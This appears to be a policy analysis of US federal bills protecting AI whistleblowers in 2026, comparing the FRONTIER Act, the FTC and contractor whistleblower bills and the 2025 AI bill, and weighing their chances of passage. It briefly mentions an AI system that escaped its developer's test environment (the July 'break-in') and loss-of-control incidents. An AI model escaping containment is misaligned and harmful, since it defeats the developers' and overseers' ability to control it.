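On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. Its text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) differs from the June draft in several ways.

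| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licensed outside review at least twice a year | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Failure of a model's safeguards | Always an incident | An incident only in more serious cases, such as loss of control |
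| State laws displaced | Laws on the development of any AI model | New duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, mostly about catastrophic risk |
| End of the displacement | After three years | None |
| Ban on retaliation | Section 113 | None |

The sponsors did not explain in their announcement why they dropped section 113. They may have wanted to keep the bill away from a committee that handles employment law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill only to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Obernolte already leads the House version of the 2025 bill, so he may also have seen no need for a second whistleblower proposal.

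Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor of the bill, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, an employee could report such an incident to the Commerce Department through a confidential channel, but the company could fire the employee for reporting it without violating the bill.

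The government would need insiders even more under the FRONTIER Act than under the draft, because the new bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could learn of such a risk from a developer's own reports or from auditors, but a developer hiding a problem would try to leave it out of its reports and conceal it from auditors.

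Willfully violating one of these suspension orders would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. A worker who reported such a violation to the FBI would be covered by the existing criminal ban on retaliating against people who report federal offenses. A manager who fired her for the report could go to prison, but she would not get her job back under that ban.

State law would help some of these workers. The FRONTIER Act's preemption does not cover bans on retaliation, so SB 53's whistleblower clause would almost certainly survive. But the bill would displace SB 53's duties to publish a framework and report incidents, and this preemption has no end date. The word "new" before "substantive obligations" leaves some doubt about whether the preemption covers laws already in force, though the sponsors clearly want a single national standard. A Californian employee who reported a breach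 of the federal duties could rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, but a contractor could not.

As of 9 September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill after the committee referrals. Sayidali and colleagues still described the Great American AI Act as a draft in August, so section 113 had apparently not been part of any introduced bill by then.

### Senator Cantwell's principles and a proposed duty of care

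Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework for frontier AI on 7 October 2026. It is a set of principles for Congress, not a bill (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The six principles call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide for both executive action and legislation.

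Cantwell's framework is a set of principles and cannot give a fired worker a legal claim, so it would affect whistleblowers only through laws that Congress based on it. Mandatory standards would make violations easier to identify. Continuous testing would give more outside evaluators access to unreleased models, and those evaluators would need protection from retaliation by developers that do not pay them. Congress would have to write that protection separately, because neither the 2025 bill nor section 113 clearly provides it.

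Senators have also been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

A duty of care could matter more to whistleblowers than any reporting deadline. It generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm, so many dangers that don't currently break any law could become violations. A law that protected only reports of violations, as section 113 may, would then cover many safety warnings. But a worker would need good reason to believe that her company had been careless, and the company would respond by listing its precautions. The dispute would be similar to the one over "failure to appropriately respond" in the 2025 bill.

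### A clause in a framework or a law of its own

A frontier AI framework gives workers specific violations to report. It is easier to show that a company missed a deadline or published a false test result than that its model is dangerous. A Labor Department investigator with no training in AI could understand such a violation, and the worker would know which agency to tell.

The disadvantage of putting a whistleblower clause in a framework is that its passage depends on bargains mostly unrelated to whistleblowers. The draft combined Section 113 with a ban on state laws, and DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The sponsors then dropped the clause when they turned part of the draft into a bill, although nobody seems to have objected to the clause itself. The new duties would also apply to only a small number of developers,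 so they would not help a worker at a hospital or bank that used AI dangerously.

A standalone law avoids those fights, but few federal rules on advanced models would exist at first. The 2025 bill makes up for this by also protecting reports of danger and weak security. It covers any federal violation related to AI, so once both bills were law, it would protect reports of FRONTIER Act breaches without an amendment, whichever passed first. The FRONTIER Act alone would create duties but leave many of the people best placed to report a breach without federal protection.

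Congress should therefore pass the 2025 bill separately, without waiting for agreement on a framework. If only a framework can pass, its sponsors should add the 2025 bill's protections for people who report dangers or weak security, instead of reviving section 113 as written. They should also protect outside auditors from retaliation by the developers they inspect, and explicitly preserve state whistleblower laws.

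## The FTC whistleblower bill and the federal contractor bill

If Congress passes no whistleblower law for AI, two bills written for much larger groups could still protect some AI workers. One would cover people who report violations at businesses overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The other would strengthen an existing law for people who work for federal contractors and grantees. In 2026 each chamber passed a different version of the contractor bill, while the FTC bill dates only from October.

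### The FTC Whistleblower Act

Representatives Jan Schakowsky of Illinois and Lori Trahan, both Democrats, and Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the FTC bill on 9 October 2026, timed to the release of a film about the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office, the bill would ban retaliation against current and former employees who report consumer protection or antitrust violations to the FTC. It would also give whistleblowers an incentive to come forward. The FTC currently has no comprehensive program for either whistleblower protections or incentives.

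The sponsors' announcement does not explain how a claim would proceed or how large a reward could be. Schakowsky and Trahan introduced an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024* (2024), which did not become law. Its terms are the best guide to what the sponsors want, but the 2026 bill may differ.

| Subject | FTC bill, 2024 version | 2025 AI bill |
|---|---|---|
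| Protected reports | Violations of any law, rule or final order that the FTC enforces | AI-related federal violations, certain dangers from AI, and weak security around the newest models |
| Recipients | The FTC, other agencies, Congress, supervisors and certain colleagues | Much the same |
| People covered | Employees, contractors and agents, and the staff of contractors and subcontractors | Employees and independent contractors |
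| Where a claim starts | In federal court, or under the procedure for federal contractors | At the Labor Department |
| Back pay | Triple | Double |
| Reward | 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, in cases worth over $1 million | None |

The 2024 version avoids several weaknesses of the 2025 bill. A data worker employed by a developer's subcontractor could bring a claim against the developer. An engineer could refuse to take part in a violation without reporting it first. The ban on retaliation would also apply when a company merely suspects that someone is about to make a report. A whistleblower would be immune from civil and criminal liability for a protected disclosure, which would remove most of the doubt about trade secrets.

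The House text also bars companies from impeding reports, for instance by threatening to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. The FTC could enforce this rule itself, as the SEC enforces its similar rule. OpenAI's exit agreements might have broken such a rule if they discouraged staff from approaching the FTC.

If the FTC collected a $20 million penalty, the whistleblower would receive a reward of between $2 million and $6 million. But money that compensates consumers does not count toward the reward, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company also broke a specific rule or order. An employee who exposed a developer's first false advertisement might therefore receive nothing.

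### AI warnings that the FTC bill would reach

False claims to consumers are the clearest case. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers after its own tests showed that the chatbot encourages some of them to harm themselves. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, so an employee who reported the advertisement would qualify. She would also qualify if she reported that the company had broken its privacy promises or illegally collected data from children.

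The bill could also cover some broken safety promises. If a developer publishes a safety framework and ignores it, the FTC might treat the framework as a deceptive statement. The agency would have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers, which is easier for a promise about chatbots and children than for one about securing unreleased models.

An employee might even be able to report a dangerous product that the company had never described as safe. The FTC can act against an "unfair" practice, meaning one likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This unfairness standard is the closest the FTC bill comes to the danger standard in the 2025 bill. The employee would still need to reasonably believe that the practice was illegal, not just dangerous.

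The 2024 version covers every law that the FTC enforces, so its reach would grow if Congress gave the agency new duties. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and the FTC enforces that requirement. An employee who reported that a platform was ignoring removal requests would therefore qualify.

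The bill would not cover most of the warnings that concern AI safety researchers. A company that secures its model weights badly or runs a risky test on an unreleased model has not necessarily deceived or injured a consumer. The FTC also has no authority over banks or most nonprofits, including many hospitals, so the bill would do little for staff who saw those institutions use AI dangerously.

### What the contractor bill would change

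The existing contractor law, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, has a counterpart, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Grassley and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act to close gaps in the two laws. Grassley's *Q&A* for National Whistleblower Day cites estimates that federal contractors outnumber the government's roughly two million civilian employees.

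The Senate's text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the floor record, would make five main changes to § 4712:

- It would protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a federal contract or grant.
- It would cover contractors and subcontractors themselves, including self-employed people, as well as their employees.
- It would expressly cover former employees, but only if they made their report before they left.
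- It would void agreements that require arbitration before a dispute arises.
- It would forbid federal officials to ask a contractor to retaliate, and let the head of the agency propose discipline for those who do.

The arbitration rule would probably help AI workers most. In 2020 a federal appeals court held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* that the current § 4712 does not stop an employer from enforcing an arbitration agreement. The limit on former employees is a weakness, because a researcher who resigned before warning Congress would not qualify. The 2025 bill would cover her.

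The bill would also mostly settle whether a reported danger must relate to a federal contract. Section 4712 currently mentions a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety in a long sentence that ends with violations "related to a Federal contract," so an employer can argue that the danger must relate to a contract too. The bill puts danger in a separate clause that doesn't mention contracts, so a developer's employee could report a dangerous consumer product that the government had never bought. Some doubt would remain because Representative Eric Burlison, who presented the House version, described it as covering dangers "related to a contract or grant," according to the Congressional Record.

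### When an AI developer's staff would qualify

Protection under the contractor laws depends on the employer's relationship with the government, not on the employee's duties. If a developer sells directly to a federal agency, an engineer who works only on its consumer chatbot is still a contractor's employee. The same is true if the developer receives a federal research grant. If the government buys the developer's model through a cloud company, the engineer would have to show that her employer is a subcontractor rather than an ordinary supplier to the cloud company.

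The form of a deal may also affect whether the contractor bill applies. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI Public Sector LLC. It was an "other transaction" agreement, a type Congress created to free the Pentagon from many procurement rules. The bill refers to contracts, subcontracts, grants and subgrants, but not to other transactions. An employer could argue that such an agreement is not a contract under the bill, or that an engineer on the parent company's payroll does not work for the subsidiary that signed it.

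These arguments might fail, but they would be expensive to fight, and Congress could prevent them by adding other transactions and affiliated companies to the definitions. An engineer's protection also depends on a business relationship she does not control, and this more basic problem would be harder for Congress to fix. If her company loses its only federal contract in March, a warning she gives in April may not be protected.

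### What the House did

The Senate first passed the contractor bill as S. 874 on 29 April 2026, according to The Lobby News' tracking page *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025), which still lists that version as held at the House desk. The Senate passed a new version, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May. The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July.

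The House and Senate texts differ mainly over intelligence work. Section 4712 currently excludes intelligence agencies, as well as reports by their contractors' staff about the agencies' activities. S. 4631 would delete this exclusion, while H.R. 5578 would keep it. The difference could affect an engineer whose company supplies a model to the National Security Agency.

On 30 November the House debated S. 4631 with an amendment. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that supporters won the voice vote, but that Representative Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision. Grothman had presented the bill, so he was almost certainly asking for a recorded vote and not trying to defeat it. No one is reported to have spoken against the bill.

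Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the postponed vote for 1 December. It is unclear whether the House held it that day. The House Clerk's *Floor Activity Summary* (2026) shows no action on the bill on 3 December and lists the next legislative business for 8 December.

The bill had almost certainly not become law by then, even if the House had passed it. The Senate would have to accept the House's amendment before the president could sign the bill, and S. 4631 was not among the passed measures that the Senate reported to the House on 3 December. The amendment might restore the exception for intelligence work, and the two chambers could disagree over that. Otherwise the main obstacle is time, because this Congress ends in early January.

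### Hidden test failures in a model with two markets

Suppose a company sells an AI medical assistant to the public and, under a Pentagon contract, to the Army. Internal tests show that it sometimes recommends dangerous doses of common drugs. Managers leave these failures out of their report to the Pentagon and advertise the assistant as proven safe. An engineer earning $300,000 a year writes to the Pentagon's inspector general and to the FTC. The company fires her, and she is out of work for a year.

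The 2025 AI bill would protect her for both letters, because the false advertisement and the misleading report both concern AI and probably break federal law. She could also rely on the danger to patients, because hiding test results is not an appropriate response to it. She would have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. Double back pay would come to $600,000.

Under the 2024 version of the FTC bill, her letter about the advertisement would be protected, and she could go straight to federal court. Triple back pay would come to $900,000, and she might also receive a reward. Her letter about the Army is less clearly protected, because misleading the Pentagon normally falls under contract or fraud law rather than consumer protection law.

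The contractor bill would protect her letter to the inspector general, both because the company misled its customer and because the assistant endangers patients. Since this is a Pentagon contract, her claim would fall under § 4701, which the bill amends in nearly the same way as § 4712. She would have three years to complain to the inspector general and could go to court if she had no relief after 210 days. Her back pay would be $300,000, without doubling. Her letter to the FTC is less clearly protected, because the law covers reports to law enforcement agencies but not to regulators in general.

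She would have much of this protection without new legislation. Section 4701 already covers employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and the False Claims Act would probably protect her if the company had billed the Pentagon based on false results. The contractor bill's main benefit to her would be a clearer right to avoid arbitration.

The three bills differ more when the facts change. In the table, the company has no federal contracts except where the table mentions the military.

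| Facts | FTC bill, 2024 version | Contractor bill | 2025 AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells to the public and the military | Covers the false advertisement | Covers the report to the inspector general | Covers both reports |
| It sells only to the military | Probably no protection | Protection | Protection |
| It sells only to the public and advertises falsely | Protection | No protection | Protection |
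| It sells only to the public and makes no safety claims | Protection only if she reasonably believes the sale is an unfair practice | No protection | Protection |
| It is still testing the model and ignores a serious danger | Probably no protection | No protection | Protection |
| It leaves its newest model's weights easy to steal | Probably no protection | No protection | Protection |
| She tells only a newspaper | No protection | No protection | No protection |

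### How much of the gap the two bills would close

Without an AI-specific law, these bills would close only a small part of the gap in whistleblower protection. The contractor bill would mostly improve protection that AI workers at federal contractors already have. The FTC bill would do more, because it would cover private companies that do no business with the government, and most leading AI products are now sold to the public. But it would mainly help people who report that a company has deceived or harmed its customers.

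The two bills would give almost no protection to a researcher who warns about an unreleased model at a company without federal contracts. Neither bill protects a warning about a danger to national security when nobody has broken the law, and neither gives special protection to reports of weak security. Grassley and his cosponsors wrote the 2025 bill for these cases.

The general bills would give an employer less room than the 2025 bill would to argue about what counts as artificial intelligence or whether a company responded appropriately to a danger. A worker with evidence of a false advertisement might prefer the FTC bill even if the 2025 bill were also in force, because she could skip the Labor Department and recover more money. Congress has good reason to pass both general bills, but it should not treat them as a substitute for protecting people who report dangers that are still legal.

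## Supporters, opponents and the chances of passage

Fifteen members of Congress sponsor the 2025 bill, and 22 organizations have asked the Senate to act on it. No company or trade association appears to have publicly opposed it. Yet by July 2026 the bill had no recorded hearing in the Senate, and the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley introduced the Senate bill with Coons, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists one later cosponsor, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. She had probably joined by September 2025, since another tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, showed 258 days without a new cosponsor as of June 2026.

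Obernolte introduced the House companion bill with Lieu as the only original cosponsor, according to U.S. Congress' *H. R. 3460* (2025). BillTrack50 lists six more cosponsors. Five are Democrats (Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Josh Harder, Mike Levin and Eugene Vindman), and the sixth is John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who has chaired the House select committee on competition with China. Across both chambers, the bill has ten Democratic and five Republican sponsors.

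The bill's supporters back it for different reasons. Obernolte has defended it on national security grounds, and its protection for people who report weak security fits Moolenaar's concern with China. Senator Chris Coons presents it as a way to oversee companies and links it to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give regulators and independent researchers information that only technology companies now have. The organizations that endorsed the bill at its introduction made other arguments, which Coons's office published with his own.

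| Reason | Who gave it | In their words |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies | Chris Coons | Congress should be "learning when it poses a substantial danger to public safety" |
| National security | Brad Carson, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Transparency in AI is "a public interest and national security imperative" |
| Workers' rights | Stephen Kohn, National Whistleblower Center | The sponsors are "taking a stand for all AI employees" |
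| AI safety | Sunny Gandhi, Encode AI | The bill is "a vital safety valve for our AI ecosystem" |
| Protection against fraud | Jacklyn DeMar, The Anti-Fraud Coalition | Insiders need protection to "best protect investors" |

These differences could matter if negotiators start to cut provisions. A supporter worried mainly about foreign theft would lose little if Congress dropped the protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, but that protection is much of the reason the AI safety groups support the legislation.

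Some people known for favoring innovation over new AI rules also like the idea of protecting whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball reacted favorably to whistleblower bills such as California's SB 53. They probably find a ban on retaliation easier to accept because it does not dictate how companies build their models.

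### The letter from 22 groups

Twenty-two organizations wrote to Bill Cassidy, the HELP Committee's chairman, in June 2025 in support of the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office lists all the signers, who are grouped here by main field.

| Field | Signers |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowing and fraud | National Whistleblower Center, Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Signals Network, The Anti-Fraud Coalition |
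| AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer and digital rights | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Labor | National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Young people and families | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
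| Other | CoFund |

In their letter to Cassidy, the groups said that insiders had been among the first to warn about new technologies more often than regulators had, and that these warnings were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal." The groups also mentioned harm to young people online, which explains why so many youth organizations signed a letter about employment law.

No AI developer or business association signed the letter, so it shows support among groups that already wanted more oversight of technology companies but gives little indication of how employers would react. It seems to have had no visible effect on the committee. A year later, LegisLetter found that the only one of HELP's 23 members to have cosponsored the bill was Hawley, who had been a sponsor from the start.

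Daniel Kokotajlo also spoke in favor of the bill at National Whistleblower Day in 2025, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The Center for AI Policy's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a report written with Psst.org and two other groups, urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

Many of the bill's supporters might oppose a package that combined it with federal preemption of state AI laws. In December 2025 a coalition of advocates who had spent years requesting whistleblower protections wrote to Congress against preemption. Their letter, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), strongly supported the 2025 bill but insisted that whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption."

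### What the companies have and have not said

Federal lobbying reports are the best place to look for opposition that isn't public, though lobbyists must disclose the issues and bills they worked on but not which side they took.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, is the only organization that LegisLetter lists as having lobbied on S. 1792, with eight filings that mention the bill. BSA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists the bill with other AI measures, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the GAIN AI Act, but gives no position on any of them. The eight filings suggest that BSA cares about the bill, but it could want the bill stopped or amended, or simply be following it for its members.

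The Business Software Alliance's public comments leave its position on the whistleblower protections unclear. In *BSA on Bipartisan Great American AI Act*, the association welcomed the June 2026 draft, which contained such protections, as a "strong basis for further bipartisan work." It said it wanted to comment on the draft's model definitions, regulatory thresholds, and auditing and reporting requirements. It did not list the whistleblower section, which may suggest that the section was not a serious worry.

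At least one organization besides BSA is lobbying on the bill. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in July names both the Senate and House versions. It describes its subject as "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence," so the organization behind it very likely supports the bill. The organization's lobbyists include two former members of Congress.

The leading developers have lobbied heavily on other issues. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Neither its $1.56 million first-quarter filing (Anthropic, 2026) nor its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (Anthropic, 2026) names the 2025 bill. The second filing names a dozen numbered bills and has a separate section on labor issues that lists three bills about AI's effect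 on jobs and the economy. The company's lobbyists were evidently following labor legislation, so the omission is somewhat stronger evidence that they did not lobby on the whistleblower bill than it would be in a shorter report. But the filing also covers "Artificial Intelligence Legislation" in general and the AI provisions of the defense bill, to which Grassley and Coons filed their amendment that quarter. Lobbying on whistleblower protections could fall under either heading.

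The other large companies' lobbying filings for the first quarter of 2026 look similar. Axios' *AI+ Government* summary of them does not list whistleblower protection among the topics. OpenAI discussed copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Google and Meta lobbied on children's online safety, copyright, chips and workforce training. Microsoft concentrated on education, tax and digital trade, among other subjects.

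Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly asked for more federal regulation, though neither appears to have endorsed the 2025 bill. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in 2025, including its whistleblower clause. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would require developers to test their models and submit to independent evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. By September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules and supporting four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

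A company with these positions would find it awkward to argue openly that it should be free to fire people who report dangers. If it disliked the bill, it could instead leave the objections to a trade association or stay silent while the committee took no action. Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act when that measure was close to becoming law, and the 2025 bill has never come so close. A scheduled committee vote would be the first real test of the industry's position.

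Employers' lawyers have come closest to criticizing the bill publicly. The law firm Fisher Phillips warned its clients about the bill's breadth but did not ask Congress to reject it. Its warning suggests that opposition might start with hospitals, banks and retailers, which have more to lose from the bill's breadth than from its rules on model security. Many of them may not have noticed the bill yet.

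### The White House

President Trump does not appear to have taken a position on the bill. His administration's main request to Congress on AI has been a law that overrides state rules. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026. A week later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the framework had exposed divisions among Republicans and left Congress with "no roadmap" for passing anything.

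That framework also warned Congress against new federal rulemaking on AI, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 2025 bill is fairly compatible with that warning because it creates no AI regulator, sets no technical standard, and sends complaints to an office that already handles them under two dozen similar laws. By June, the IAPP was describing a "recent pivot" by Trump toward oversight of the most advanced models. Such a shift would remove one possible reason for the White House to object to the bill.

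In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The accord could help or hurt the bill's chances. Members of Congress who want to avoid legislating can cite it as evidence that the companies are already acting. But a voluntary commitment gives a fired employee no legal claim, and a company that broke one would not necessarily break any law. The accord will also increase the number of safety staff and auditors who might discover something alarming, though the 2025 bill would do little to protect the auditors.

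### Why the bill has not moved

If nobody is fighting the bill, the simplest explanation for its lack of progress is that the leaders of its committees have not made it a priority. HELP, which has the Senate bill, also handles health care, drug regulation and education, and Cassidy has given no public reason for not acting on it. The House companion bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce, and BillTrack50 shows no action since the referral.

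More cosponsors would not necessarily have helped, because the majority party's priorities seem to matter more. LegisLetter's list of other labor bills includes the Raise the Wage Act, a Democratic bill that had 169 House cosponsors but had not moved since its referral in April 2025. The Modern Worker Empowerment Act, a Republican bill, had only 23 but reached the House calendar in February 2026. Republicans controlled the committee.

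Floor time was also short. In June, Parameter's *Anthropic CEO warns AI threatens global security like nuclear arms* listed a digital currency bill, housing legislation and the renewal of surveillance powers as competing for time in the weeks before the August recess. Trump wanted Congress to put military spending and voter identification first. The shortage of floor time explains the lack of a floor vote better than the lack of a hearing, since a committee can hold a hearing while the full Senate is busy.

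The dispute over preempting state AI laws has probably hurt the bills' chances more, because it divides people who agree about whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI calls Obernolte the "driving force" behind a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws through the Republican budget bill. Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate whistleblower bill, led the effort to remove that provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress first passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

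The evidence suggests that the whistleblower bill is more likely a low priority than the target of a deliberate plan to withhold it for bargaining or a hidden campaign to kill it. The dispute over preemption does give negotiators a reason to hold back popular measures such as whistleblower protection, which supporters of preemption could offer to its critics. But Obernolte and Trahan, who combined the two in their June draft, kept only preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which is hard to explain if they saw whistleblower protection as an important bargaining chip.

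### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

The July 2026 break-in gave the bill's supporters their best example and increased interest in AI legislation generally. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though he cautioned that regulation might not come quickly.

Most of this energy has gone into rules for the models themselves. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the break-in by requesting new language on containing AI systems and a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In October, on the same day that Senator Cantwell released her principles, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House,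 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). These proposals can all pass without the 2025 bill, and they compete with it for attention.

Grassley and Coons made the sponsors' most serious attempt to pass the protections before the break-in, when they filed their defense amendment in June.

### Four remaining routes

As of 5 December 2026, the 119th Congress has 29 days left, including the holidays. The sponsors can still try three ways of passing the protections before it ends, or start again in January.

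| Route | What would have to happen |
|---|---|
| Defense bill | Negotiators include the provisions in the final text, and both chambers pass it |
| Framework bill | Sponsors add whistleblower protections to a broader AI bill, and both chambers pass it |
| Unanimous consent | No senator objects to taking the bill from HELP and passing it, and the House then passes the same text |
| Reintroduction | The sponsors file a new bill in the 120th Congress and begin again in committee |

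Of the three immediate routes, only the defense bill has a deadline that Congress almost always meets, but the whistleblower provisions are not known to be in the text under negotiation.

There is also some pressure to keep unrelated AI measures out of the defense bill. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, asked Congress in November to pass the bill without provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. He objected to export controls, not whistleblower protections. But if negotiators settled the dispute by dropping every contested AI provision, a whistleblower section could be dropped too.

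A framework bill has more political attention but is much further from passage. When the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* already said that time was running out for Congress to act in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would also need a new section to protect whistleblowers.

Another House bill would suit the whistleblower provisions better. Lieu and Obernolte have introduced a package that draws on the recommendations of their bipartisan AI task force, whose 24 members came from 20 committees, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. It covers standards, research, federal use of AI and workforce training, and Lieu said it "is not designed to be controversial." It would also protect people who report AI safety risks, and it avoids the question of preemption, according to an interview that Lieu's office republished. Groups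 that oppose accepting preemption in exchange for whistleblower protections would therefore have nothing to object to. But the package is so broad that many committees can claim a say in it, and a few weeks in December are very little time to satisfy them all.

In June, Brian Gardner, a policy analyst at the investment bank Stifel, put the chance of any AI legislation passing at under 30 percent, according to Parameter. This is the one attributed estimate, but it is only a rough guide to this bill's chances because it covered every AI bill in Congress and predates the Hugging Face break-in.

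In theory, unanimous consent is the fastest route. The Senate passed Grassley's contractor whistleblower bill this way in May 2026, so he knows how to clear such a measure with his colleagues. But more than six months later, the two chambers had still not agreed on one text.

The AI bill would be harder to pass than the contractor bill because it would create new liability for private employers across the economy, while the contractor bill mostly strengthens existing duties for organizations that take federal money. One senator acting for any of those employers could block the AI bill without publicly explaining why. Cassidy would also have to let it leave his committee, and the House would then need to pass it before 3 January.

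### The sponsors and committees in 2027

A senator can reintroduce a bill without anyone else's agreement. Four of the seven Senate sponsors could do so, since their terms run beyond January 2027 and they did not seek another office in the midterms.

| Senate sponsor | Current term ends | Position after the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley (R) | January 2029 | Seat not on the ballot |
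| Brian Schatz (D) | January 2029 | Seat not on the ballot |
| Josh Hawley (R) | January 2031 | Seat not on the ballot |
| Elissa Slotkin (D) | January 2031 | Seat not on the ballot |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | January 2031 | Ran for governor of Tennessee; would leave the Senate on taking that office |
| Amy Klobuchar (D) | January 2031 | Ran for governor of Minnesota; would leave the Senate on taking that office |
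| Chris Coons (D) | January 2027 | Seat on the ballot |

Every House seat was on the ballot, including those of Obernolte and Lieu. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, so it does not depend on which party holds the majority. Grassley's term runs through the end of the next Congress, so the bill could keep its main author.

Grassley will have less influence from January 2027, when he reaches the Republican limit of six years as chairman of the same committee. He led the Judiciary Committee for four years from 2015 and has led it again since January 2025. The committee never controlled the bill, but its chairman can hold hearings on AI whistleblowers, demand records from companies and publicize what he learns.

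The leadership of HELP matters more. Cassidy's current term ends in January, and the Senate will not formally set its committees until the new Congress meets. A change in the party that chairs HELP would not by itself give the bill a champion there, because neither Cassidy nor Bernie Sanders, the senior member on the Democratic side, had cosponsored it by June 2026. In the House, BillTrack50's list of cosponsors does not include Tim Walberg or Bobby Scott, the senior Republican and Democrat on Education and Workforce.

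The sponsors could use the new start to avoid these committees. Congress assigns bills to committees largely by subject, so a version focused on the theft of models or the reporting of federal crimes might go to Judiciary, though the Labor Department procedure would still give HELP a strong claim to it. Recruiting a senior member of HELP as a sponsor before filing would be simpler. The 22 groups wrote to the HELP chairman only after his committee had received the bill, and he had no stake in its success.
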